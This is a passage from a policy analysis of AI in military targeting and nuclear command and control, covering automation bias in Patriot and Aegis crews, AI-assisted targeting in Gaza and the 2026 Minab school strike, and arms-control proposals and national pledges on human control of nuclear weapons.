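Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and the Navy had trained their crews to treat similar machines very differently. Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. On an Aegis ship, several sailors help identify a track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that the IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to get as many aircraft as possible to look at an unidentified contact.

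The comparison shows that an armed force can change how people use a weapon without changing the weapon, but it does not show which approach is safer. The Army and Navy defend different things in different surroundings, and Kahn and colleagues do not give the number of engagements, so error rates cannot be compared. Flight 655 carried roughly a hundred times as many people as died in the Patriot shootdowns, but that reflects the size of an airliner. The 1991 manual also had its own default: if time was short and no correct IFF reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Sailors who had learned to doubt their equipment would still fire on the basis of missing data.

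In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg*, another Aegis ship, shot down an American F/A-18 returning to its carrier in the Red Sea. Both fliers ejected safely. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that a Navy investigation blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. *Navy's Shocking Mistake*, a partisan account of the inquiry from Conservative Free Press, adds that the ship's IFF was degraded and that its tired crew mistook the jets for cruise missiles. If that account is right, the Navy, which prefers human judgement, made almost the same error as the Patriot crews because it had not kept up the training and equipment that judgement depended on.

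ARI argues that opacity and brittleness are design problems rather than operator problems, and that the conditions for real oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. The faults in Patriot's displays fit that view, but its default mode and drills do not, because the Army could have changed both with an order.

### Target lists in Gaza

AI-assisted targeting software works at an earlier stage than air defence crews, who judge objects already moving towards them. It searches intelligence for people and places to attack. Arab News describes several such systems that Israeli forces have reportedly used in Gaza, including Habsora ("the Gospel") and Lavender. They use surveillance feeds, communications data and existing databases to propose targets, and also recommend munitions and strike schedules.

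Analysts reportedly went from proposing about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day. These figures do not measure how many of the proposed targets were correct. The Israeli outlet +972 reported that Lavender's long lists received only cursory human checks.

Careful checking of 100 targets a day would still have been possible with enough people. If each target needed an hour's review, the work would take about 13 people on eight-hour shifts. When software drafts targets faster, an army that keeps the same number of reviewers has to spend less time on each target. The public evidence on Gaza comes mostly from journalists' sources, and without an independent audit, outsiders cannot tell how many wrong targets the faster process produced or how the older one would have performed in the same war.

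### Target lists in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds, although planners could have prepared many of the targets beforehand.

US forces used the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, which combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence for planners and commanders. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest, but does not create targets directly. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" but did not name them. He said the tools cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

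People familiar with a Pentagon review gave a slightly more modest figure, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. They said staff used to spend hours preparing a proposed target list, which includes checking that each target fits the operation's aims, and that Maven helped reduce much of that work to minutes.

### The school in Minab

One of the targets on the first day was the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. There is strong evidence that American missiles hit it. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. In March a US official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary military assessment had found the United States at fault. The Trump administration first tried to blame Iran. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the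 administration had still not directly accepted responsibility.

The number of dead is less certain. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave at least 175 in March, and Michigan Public at least 165. In April the prosecutor in Minab announced a final toll of 156, which *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks down as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Bloomberg counts more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media have given a higher figure of 168 children and 14 teachers. The prosecutor's count is the most specific, though he is an official of a country at war. All these sources agree that most of the dead were children.

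The error began years before any AI program processed it. The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* describes commercial satellite images that show walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings in 2018. Some American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* shows that the school also had a website and had been easy to find online for years.

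Targeting officials reportedly used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. But an image of that age would date from about 2019, after the pitch and the walls had appeared. Perhaps the image was older than reported, or the buildings were visible and nobody recognised them as a school.

Accounts of AI's role rely mostly on anonymous officials. Bloomberg interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, and reported that Pentagon investigators had found the main causes to be flawed intelligence, old images and over-reliance on AI. Most later press articles repeat Bloomberg's report, so they add little confirmation. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays the central claim that some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. If so, they made an error of omission, like the students in the simulated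 cockpit.

CNN's sources gave a different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but people repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". In that account the software was right and people overruled it, as on the *Vincennes*. Both accounts could be true if they concern different programs or different staff, but they point to different remedies, because more automatic alerts would help only staff who were waiting for one, not those already ignoring them.

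Palantir denies that its software was at fault, and says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. After the strike, it added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter said the tools had already found some anomalies. If so, automated checks could also have been useful before the strike.

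AI use in the campaign is therefore confirmed, but the evidence that it was used to prepare this strike comes from leaks. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* rightly notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. Officials also blamed cuts to the teams that work to reduce civilian harm, and an order to make the first assault overwhelming, which left less time to finalise targets. No member of those teams reviewed the site. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that using such old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. A fact-finding mission reporting to the UN Human Rights Council later found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The White House rejected that finding.

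The Pentagon's own report on the Iran school strike might settle some of this. Officials told Bloomberg in October that it had been nearly complete for months and that senior officials planned to withhold it until at least after the November midterm elections. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was still going on. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that the House and Senate were each considering provisions to force its release.

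### What applies to nuclear forces

Agahi uses Minab as a warning for nuclear command, because staff in that case relied on AI-assisted assessments without properly checking the underlying intelligence. The comparison fits nuclear planning better than early warning. Planners choose targets from records that can go out of date, like the old database entry about a building in the Minab case, and nobody visits the sites to check. Early warning relies on live signals from sensors rather than stored records of this kind.

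Conventional and nuclear forces both work under time pressure, and both must decide how to use the time that software saves. If Maven reduced hours of work to minutes, Central Command could have used some of those hours to check whether each site was still military. Instead, it seems to have used them to carry out the order for a massive first assault. Nuclear planners who gained five minutes from faster warning would face a similar choice between more checking and an earlier launch.

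Another shared problem is that people see a label without the evidence for it. A Patriot operator saw a target labelled a threat but did not see how weak the grounds for that label were. A planner who reads "military facility" cannot tell that nobody has looked at the building for years. A president or NORAD officer would have the same problem if a program reported a probable attack without showing which sensors agreed.

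Armed forces also tend to measure what is easy to count. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, including the Minab school, which counts the same as a missile launcher in that total. Nuclear officials could likewise report how many tracks a program sorted or how many minutes it saved, but neither number would show whether the program had missed a launch.

Other lessons transfer badly to nuclear forces, whose crews can rehearse but cannot learn from a series of real attacks. Conventional forces use their equipment all the time. Patriot crews have fired at real missiles, and after a mistake investigators can examine the wreckage, the recordings and the surviving operators. The Army, the Navy and Palantir could all make changes and see how those changes worked in the next engagement.

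One decision in a conventional war also does far less harm than one in a nuclear war. On 1 March, the second day of the Iran war, a drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. Radar had not detected it, and a loudspeaker had announced "all clear" about 20 minutes earlier, so the soldiers had taken off their protective gear, according to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). No source suggests that AI was involved. The Army's investigators still judged that it had made "every effort" to protect the soldiers, and CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* quotes their finding that the defences stopped most of the Iranian strikes. An air defence that misses some attackers can still be well worth having, but nobody would accept a nuclear system that avoided only most mistaken launches.

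Finally, the rules for authorising a nuclear launch are much stricter. A Patriot crew can fire within its standing orders, and in automatic mode the system fires unless someone stops it. A nuclear launch needs an order from the president, so a wrong label on a screen cannot start one directly. This is a real protection, but it depends on what the president knows. Humans probably made the final decision at Minab, as Cooper promised, and operators approved the semi-automatic Patriot launches. In both cases they had the authority to stop the attack but lacked the information or time to see why they should.

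### Shared sensors and networks

Conventional systems can also affect nuclear decisions directly. Conventional and nuclear systems already share the infrared warning satellites, and the Pentagon wants to connect many more of its networks. Its plan for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, described in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), would link sensors and commanders across the armed forces. The plan has three parts, "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI is central to "make sense", in which software organises and analyses incoming data. One of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications.

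Shanahan worries most about AI influence that nobody notices. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many more conventional networks and sensors feed or could feed into them. Even if officers closely watched AI inside the nuclear system, a program outside it could shape the intelligence they receive. He gives Project Maven's image-recognition models as an example. Leaders might not know that AI had influenced their understanding of events, and in a crisis they might have no time to ask.

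This could happen without any fault in the nuclear sensors. Suppose that during a conventional war, a targeting program wrongly labels a column of trucks as mobile nuclear launchers leaving their base. The label passes into an intelligence summary, and senior officers conclude that the enemy is preparing to strike. They would then put more trust in any warning that followed, and, as in the earlier calculation, that alone could make an ordinary false alarm look almost certainly real. They might also treat the mislabelled trucks and the false alarm as independent signs of an attack, although the alarm followed the report only by coincidence.

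Keeping the systems completely apart would also have drawbacks. Crews who use the same satellites to track conventional missiles get practice on real launches, which nuclear warning alone would rarely give them. At Minab, analysts correctly noticed the new walls in 2019, but the information never reached the people choosing targets because the two databases were not connected. A link between them might have saved the school. But a similar link could carry the false report about the trucks to the president, unless the officers who receive it can see its source and when somebody last checked it.

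## What arms control advocates object to and propose

Arms control advocates regard a human in the loop as necessary but insufficient, because a president misled by a false report about trucks would still have full control of his nuclear weapons. Daryl Kimball, executive director of the Arms Control Association, told an audience near Rome in July 2026 that keeping a human in the loop could not prevent every kind of accident that AI might cause in nuclear command or targeting (*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026). A month later, in the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), he called the principle "woefully insufficient".

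### False confidence

Shanahan, the retired lieutenant general, makes this argument in the most detail. He set up Project Maven and was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, so he is criticising a technology he helped to introduce. In 2025 he warned that AI may create "false confidence" in the information that shapes leaders' understanding of a crisis.

An intelligence summary might draw on a two-day-old satellite image, a poorly translated radio message and an analyst's guess. An officer who reads all three can see how weak they are. If software merges them into one symbol on a map, that symbol looks as reliable as one based on good evidence. The president could then make a careful and entirely human decision based on false information.

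Shanahan thinks people underestimate the risk that analysts outside the nuclear forces will use language models to write assessments that later reach nuclear planners. The models have little relevant history to learn from, since nuclear weapons have been used in war only twice. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options. Disclosure would take little effort, but it would become less useful as AI spread. If nearly every assessment carried the same notice, readers would not know which ones to doubt. A notice would help more if it identified which passages AI had written and who had checked them.

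He is also concerned about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks across computer networks with little supervision. He writes that it is far harder to enforce prohibitions on an agent than to direct it towards a task. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) told an audience in Washington in September that AI might do more harm by shaping what commanders believe and acting on their behalf than by being given direct authority over nuclear weapons.

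In 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. Kimball quotes Admiral Correll, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because it helps interpret large streams of data. False confidence could arise in interpreting such data, although Correll's statement does not show that AI has a role in warning or launch procedures.

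Shanahan does not assume that people always judge better than machines, and he is "equally wary" of officers who dismiss a machine's report in favour of instinct, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. He also accepts that some effects of AI may differ little from older problems, since staff have always condensed reports for their superiors. But he worries that small errors in many connected programs could combine during a crisis, when nobody has time to trace them.

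### Uncertainty and deterrence

Kimball argues that AI "introduces new uncertainties to the already uncertain deterrence equation". Each side would have to guess what the other's software might output and how much the other side's leaders would trust it. He also warns that if conventional and nuclear forces share command networks, a problem he calls "entanglement", a cyberattack meant to disrupt a conventional operation could look like an attempt to disable the nuclear arsenal.

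Uncertainty does not always weaken deterrence. In Schelling's theory, a risk that nobody fully controls can make both sides more cautious. The strategist Colin Gray argued in 1980 that stability can survive rapid and unpredictable technological change if rivals keep a tolerable military balance. Shanahan replies that late nineteenth-century naval competitions involved well-understood technology, whereas nobody yet knows how well AI will perform in war. Kimball's argument is most convincing about technical faults, which an enemy cannot prevent by showing restraint.

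Kimball also says a growing body of research strongly suggests that "unconstrained" use of AI would increase the risk of nuclear war. The experiments and simulations support parts of this claim, such as the danger that people will accept wrong advice, but none measured the overall risk. American officials are not asking for unconstrained use, but they disagree with Kimball about which constraints are necessary.

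### When delay is useful

Officials mostly treat delay as a drawback. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded by scientists who built the first atomic bombs, brought together more than 60 specialists in AI and nuclear policy. According to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), one panellist argued that a slow response can calm a crisis because it leaves time for diplomacy. The federation concluded that "preserving the option of restraint is itself a policy objective".

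Arms control advocates argue that a nuclear command system can be too efficient. If software drafts strike options in two minutes instead of two hours, the leader may decide before an ambassador calls, the enemy pulls back its troops or an early report is found to be wrong. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, adds that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-written lists of options that omit more creative solutions.

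Delay helps only if people use it well. Spending two hours retyping data does not make anyone calmer, and planners who finished sooner could use the time to check their work. During a missile's flight, every minute spent processing radar signals leaves the president less time to decide. The argument for delay is therefore stronger for planning in a slow crisis than for the initial processing of sensor data. Supporters of quick response also worry that an enemy might take more risks if it expected its opponent to deliberate for days.

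### The moral argument and the Rome Declaration

Kimball gave his July speech at the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War, held from 14 to 16 July at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that more than 200 people took part, including nuclear specialists, religious leaders and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reports that more than a dozen laureates signed a declaration in Rome on the last day.

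Some participants objected to AI on moral grounds. Catholic Culture's *Nobel laureates, Catholic prelates adopt Rome Declaration* (2026) quotes Cardinal Baldassare Reina, who said no machine could be "placed at the center of decisions upon which the survival of humanity depends". One reason for this view is that a program, unlike a person, cannot understand what a nuclear attack means, hesitate before ordering one or answer for it afterwards. If a program started a war by mistake, responsibility would be divided among programmers, testers and the officers who approved it, and might not rest clearly on anyone. Shanahan likewise counts moral judgement among the human qualities that machines cannot replicate.

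Lowther's complaint that critics expect perfection only from machines also applies here. If a machine really made nuclear war less likely, rejecting it to keep a person responsible could lead to millions of deaths. This reply is powerful only if someone can show that the machine is safer, and nobody has. The moral argument applies more clearly to launch decisions than to warning software, which few people would describe as making a decision. It still applies to warning and advice in one respect, because a president who approves a recommendation he cannot check is responsible for the order but has little control over what it is based on.

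The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) is usually called the Rome Declaration. Its signatories say that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and they want a treaty to prohibit "the reckless integration of artificial intelligence" into nuclear command, control and launch systems. They do not define "reckless", so a government could sign such a treaty and claim that none of its own projects are reckless. Clarke reports that Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a security policy organisation, called the declaration a useful starting point whose practical value would depend on what follows.

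Arms control advocates also call for "fail-safe reviews", in which a government searches its own nuclear forces for ways that someone could use or manipulate them without authorisation. A government could begin a review without a treaty or its rivals' consent. However, much of the result would have to remain secret, so outsiders could not easily judge how thorough the review had been.

### How much AI the critics would accept

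Higgins (2025) wrote *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* as an intern at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The paper accepts AI in early warning only if officers can check its conclusions against independent sources and the warning system still works when the AI fails. Higgins also argues that any time saved should be used to make better decisions rather than faster ones. In a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, another American organisation working to reduce nuclear dangers, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) also list improved confidence in warnings as a possible benefit of new commercial technology.

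The table compares this position with three others. The federation's entry comes from policy options it published for discussion, which individual participants did not necessarily endorse.

| Source | Uses they accept | Uses they would forbid or restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Higgins | Early warning, with independent checks and a fallback without AI | The launch decision |
| Federation of American Scientists | Maintenance, logistics, sorting of images, search for cyber weaknesses | Launch authority; decision support allowed only within tight limits |
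| Shanahan | Warhead design, weapon safety and security | The launch decision, and any other use that evaluation shows to be too dangerous |
| Kimball | Early warning, if physically disconnected from launch authority | Choosing nuclear targets |

None of these advocates rejects AI throughout NC3. In setting a condition for warning software, Kimball assumes that such software will exist. Cybersecurity is among the least disputed uses, and Scharre and Depp count it as progress. Even there, the federation recommends software that finds weak points, a more limited role than disconnecting part of the network by itself.

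The specialists at the federation's meeting were more doubtful about merging data from early-warning sites than about using AI to analyse intelligence. Higgins is more optimistic about early warning than they were. They disagree partly because nobody has published a test of how warning officers perform with such software.

Other critics oppose the nuclear order itself. Pugwash, an international network of scientists that works for disarmament, calls that order "fundamentally flawed" in *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026). Kimball describes deterrence as "a scheme for making war less probable by making nuclear war more probable" and accuses nuclear-armed states of squandering hundreds of billions of dollars on their arsenals. For people who hold this view, safer software leaves the main danger in place.

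Opponents of modernisation need to explain what should happen to old warning systems while governments negotiate disarmament, which could take decades. An ageing radar that fails more often may cause false alarms. The Rome Declaration partly avoids this problem because it asks states both to stop expanding their arsenals and to improve crisis communications. Someone can consistently oppose a new missile and support a new radar. In the American budget, new delivery systems and their weapons cost about four times as much as modernising NC3.

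### A moratorium

The broadest remedy would be a moratorium on new AI in nuclear decision-making. Governments would add none to threat assessment, planning or the drafting of options until they had agreed on rules or tests. Officials would not have to judge each tool separately, and a tool bought for one purpose could not gradually be put to another. But Kimball, Shanahan and the signatories in Rome do not go that far. Shanahan writes that "the goal is not to halt AI adoption", and a ban on reckless integration implies that some integration is acceptable.

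A moratorium might also block improvements in safety. A general pause on new software in 1980 would have delayed the message checks that NORAD installed after the June false alarms. A pause today might delay a program that recognises when a satellite sensor is faulty. Nobody has independently measured how much safety such programs would add, so neither supporters nor opponents of a moratorium can show how much safety would be lost.

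A moratorium would also be difficult to word. If "AI" included rule-based programs, as it does in Mishra and Reiner's definition, the moratorium could prevent repairs to software that the warning system already relies on. Governments could avoid this by limiting the moratorium to machine learning, or just to language models, but then they would have to decide how to treat systems that combine several techniques.

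### Excluding particular functions

Kimball would forbid AI-assisted software from choosing targets for nuclear war plans or helping to choose new ones during a nuclear war, which is called "adaptive nuclear targeting". His rule would probably prohibit part of what Peters proposes, and it would stop Cotton's planning tool from suggesting what to strike. It would also apply to Vaddi's idea of using AI to identify targets already destroyed, if the software then recommended others.

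The strike on the school in Minab is an argument against such a broad rule, because automated checks might have exposed the outdated record behind it. A narrower rule could let software question or remove a target but not propose one. It would also have to prevent software from proposing targets indirectly, for example by ranking sites in an intelligence summary that planners then copied.

AI companies could reinforce such exclusions by refusing to supply models for launch decisions, as the federation suggests. Kimball thinks company leaders have a moral responsibility to help but cannot be counted on, because they profit from the spread of AI. Even if one company refused, a government could buy from another or train its own model. He therefore wants legislation and international agreements.

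### Separating AI from launch systems

Kimball would require early-warning algorithms to be physically disconnected from nuclear launch authority. This would prevent a software fault or an intruder from turning a false alarm directly into a launch order. In the American system, people already stand between warning and launch, so the rule would mainly prevent future connections. For example, the Defense Innovation Unit wants its missile-threat software to link directly to automated command systems, and the rule would prevent the Pentagon from extending that link to nuclear launch.

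A "data diode" is a device that lets data travel in only one direction. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, which relays a South China Morning Post article, describes a proposal to pass intelligence to command centres through these devices, with a human operator at each one. A diode would prevent the command centre from sending anything back, but false data could still travel in the permitted direction, so the operator would have to notice that something was wrong.

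Physical separation protects well against a machine that launches by itself. Its main limit is that it does little to stop a president from launching because a machine has misled him, which is what worries Shanahan. In the June 1980 false alarm, a duty officer, not a computer, ordered the bomber crews to start their engines.

Separation could also remove useful protections. Software that detects intruders has to monitor the network it defends, and Neuman's proposed routing program would have to run on the network that carries launch orders. A strict rule would exclude both from launch systems. Engineers could partly avoid this problem by examining a copy of the network's traffic elsewhere, but the results might arrive too late to stop a fast attack.

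Kimball also wants automatic "tripwires" inside command systems to block any step towards nuclear use that lacks human approval. This automation would support the "never" requirement by preventing unauthorised use. Like permissive action links, however, the tripwires could weaken the "always" requirement if a fault made them reject a genuine order. Designers would need to know how often that might happen before installing them.

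### Assessing the risks first

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a policy fellow proposes a common set of tests for AI used in NC3 and in maintaining the warhead stockpile. STRATCOM, the Pentagon's policy and research offices, and the agency that maintains the warheads would write the tests. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would apply them.

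There would be three main kinds of test. Testers would measure how often a model invented false information under realistic conditions. They would also observe people using it when tired, distracted or under pressure, to see how much they relied on it and whether they supervised it properly. Specialists would attack the system as an enemy might, for example by altering its training data. Observing users is particularly valuable because laboratory experiments on automation bias have mostly used students and members of the public.

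The memo also proposes adding two offices of AI specialists to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates modernisation between the defence and energy departments. They could then raise problems while the council was still setting requirements, before other equipment came to depend on the software and made faults much harder to correct.

These tests could find dangerous systems, but they could not prove that a warning program would almost never give a false alarm, since that would take years of observation. The memo does not specify how badly a tool would have to perform for the Pentagon to reject it. STRATCOM would also help assess software that its own commanders wanted. Kimball's proposal for independent audits would reduce this conflict of interest, though the auditors would need access to some of the government's most closely held secrets.

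Officials who already complain about slow approvals could reasonably object to another layer of review. They have a good case against it for maintenance software, whose errors soon become obvious. For software that assesses an attack, a year's delay in adoption seems a minor drawback unless the existing system is becoming unsafe. The federation's proposal allows for this difference by applying stricter oversight where a failure could affect escalation.

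Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, suggests checking the people as well as the software. In a paper written for the federation's meeting, he argues that the American military should expand its Personnel Reliability Program, which vets those who work with nuclear weapons, as AI enters nuclear command. His reason is that some people have reportedly changed their behaviour after interacting with AI systems. The extra vetting would be easy to add to existing procedures, but it would not help when a reliable officer has good reason to trust an AI system's answer that turns out to be wrong.

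### Firebreaks

The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a project to find more specific remedies. The network is working with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, with funding from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The partners consider earlier recommendations "tentative and scattershot". They plan to have specialists in AI and nuclear operations write a menu of policies, test these in tabletop exercises for the United States, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the policies would work there.

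Such a menu might include Kimball's separation rule, tripwires and targeting ban. Kimball credits the project's coordinator, Xiaodon Liang, with helping to inform his speech. Testing the remedies in exercises is sensible, since a rule that seems clear on paper may confuse officers in a crisis. But Shanahan calls exercises "crucial, yet insufficient", because no simulation can reproduce the whole command system during a real emergency.

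The federation uses "firebreak" to mean an administrative barrier. An agency that wanted to use a maintenance or monitoring tool for a more sensitive task would need a new review, new tests and new authorisation. In the Defense Innovation Unit's software, for example, switching from human supervision to full automation would become a formal decision instead of a change of settings. Commanders might object that they could not wait for authorisation during a war, so the agency could test and approve emergency uses in advance, or decide in peacetime that some changes are never acceptable.

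### Gaining minutes through policy

The signatories in Rome also want states to "move away from launch-on-warning and prompt-retaliatory postures" and to extend decision time. Advocates of this step want to give a president more time by removing the need to launch before an enemy's warheads land. Software might save five minutes during a half-hour missile flight, but without that need the president could wait until hours or days after the flight ends.

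The extra time would be especially useful for recognising false alarms. In the illustration based on Barrett and colleagues' model, 5% of false alarms remained unexplained after 15 minutes, and about 0.25%, or one in 400, would remain so after 30 minutes. Any that remained would soon become obvious because no warheads would explode, which is clearer evidence than even a very good warning program could provide.

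This remedy would also weaken the case for automating the assessment of warnings, because officers could take longer to decide whether an attack was real. Fast, accurate warning would still help the president reach safety and allow bombers to take off. Some modernisation would become more important, however, because a country that planned to absorb a first strike would need leaders and communications that could survive it, including flying command posts and links to submarines.

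Those who want to keep the option of a prompt launch worry most about this requirement. An enemy might be more tempted to strike if it expected to cut off the leadership and knew that no American missile would launch before its own missiles arrived. This objection is strongest for a country with few submarines or vulnerable communications.

A president could also announce the change without carrying it out. If officers continued to practise launching within minutes, the president might feel the same pressure in a crisis, and nothing would stop him from returning to the old policy. For the change to have much effect, the military would have to alter its war plans, its exercises and the script for missile conferences.

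Kimball goes further, proposing that nuclear-armed states agree that the "sole purpose" of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. A commander would then have no authorised nuclear response to a conventional or cyber attack, however the software assessed the attack. The usual objection is that allies may depend on the American threat to use nuclear weapons against a large conventional invasion. This objection is mainly about alliances, but a government would have to settle it before adopting Kimball's proposal.

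### Software that nobody can count

Any agreement to restrict AI would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles. Kimball proposes a freeze on strategic launchers. He says Russia and the United States each have fewer than 800, China has about 550, and Britain and France have about 96 together. States could monitor much of the freeze from a distance, because silos and submarines are large and difficult to move or hide all at once. A program, however, can be copied in minutes, and an inspector could not be sure that the version they examined was still running a day later.

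Panda explains why inspectors cannot simply apply their methods for nuclear materials to AI. Nuclear weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency can define how much of each is significant. There is no equivalent threshold for a dangerous AI system. Some people propose using computing power as the measure, but a system's abilities also depend on data, training methods and design. The difficulty is even greater for nuclear command, because a fairly small program could influence an important decision.

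Inspection would create its own risks. To show that its warning software was safe, a country would have to reveal how it worked, which could help an enemy deceive the software. According to the federation's memo, countries may also be unable to verify that others' nuclear weapons remain under human control. Physical separation might be easier to inspect than code because an inspector could examine a one-way link, but the inspector could not prove that no second link existed elsewhere.

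Kimball proposes that countries report regularly to an international group of government experts, which would discuss how each country used AI and what precautions it took. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* recommends judging the new American-Chinese talks on AI as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate. Such steps cannot stop a country determined to cheat, but they may prevent a harmless project from looking threatening. However, a report could alarm a rival if it revealed more automation than the rival expected. Shanahan notes that merely believing another state is reducing human oversight could be destabilising.

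Officials who fear falling behind have some reason for concern. SIPRI (2026) reports that China is pursuing military AI capabilities similar to America's, even as Chinese experts warn of escalation and difficulty assigning responsibility. But how much a rival's compliance matters depends on what a government would give up by holding back. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, recommends examining AI inside nuclear command separately from AI that affects the balance of nuclear forces. If China adopted unreliable warning software, the United States would face more danger, but adopting similar software would not reduce it. Restraint in American research could, however, leave the United States at a disadvantage if China learned to track American submarines.

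## What governments have promised and what the wording allows

No country can inspect another's command software, so the value of a promise about AI in nuclear forces depends on its wording and on whether the government keeps it. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised some form of human control over nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The association lists no such statement from Israel or North Korea.

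In a nuclear decision, officers and machines inform a leader, the leader decides, and the forces execute the order. The table shows which of these three functions each of the main texts covers. Several of the texts come from the review conferences that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) hold every few years. The Russian wording is an unofficial machine translation.

| Text | Informing | Deciding | Executing |
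|---|---|---|---|
| Joint paper by the United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "Human control and involvement" in all critical actions | Assumes that governments decide | Same as for informing |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for all critical actions | Assumes that the president decides | Same as for informing |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | Not covered | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Not covered |
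| Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 | Not part of its principle on human action | Assumes that the president decides | "Positive human actions" |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | Unclear | Humans take "the ultimate responsibility" | Weapons systems stay "under human control" |
| Indian statement, February 2026 | Not covered | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" stay under human control | Not covered |
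| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" in all cases | Assumes that the president decides | Same as for informing |
| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Unclear | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" | Unclear |
| Pakistani statement to the UN | Not covered | Supports "meaningful human control" | Not covered |

Pakistan has accepted broader language elsewhere. Along with the United States, Britain and France, it endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. The blueprint repeats the joint paper's words about informing and executing decisions.

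The American promise changed slightly between 2022 and 2026. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. This wording let the government choose which actions were critical, and Cotton named none when he used similar words in the Senate. The Trump administration's 2026 report promises a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the decisions. It omits "critical" but no longer promises a human for each action, so one officer somewhere in the process might be enough.

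The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop concerns weapons that need a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. Software that informs a president does not fire at targets, so the definition does not specify what an officer supervising it has to do.

### One program in three versions

Engineers could build at least three versions of a program that classifies a missile launch as a probable attack and ranks three responses for the president. In the reviewed version, an officer has to approve the classification and the ranking before the president sees them. In the direct version, both appear on the president's screen without anyone checking them first. In the automatic version, the president switches the program on during a crisis, and it carries out the top-ranked response unless he stops it.

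The reviewed version would probably comply with every text in the table, even if the officer looked at the screen for three seconds and pressed "accept". No text states how long a check must take or what evidence the officer must see. Pakistan's word "meaningful" comes closest to ruling out a cursory check, but Pakistan does not define it. Experiments on automation bias suggest that people in this position often miss a machine's mistakes.

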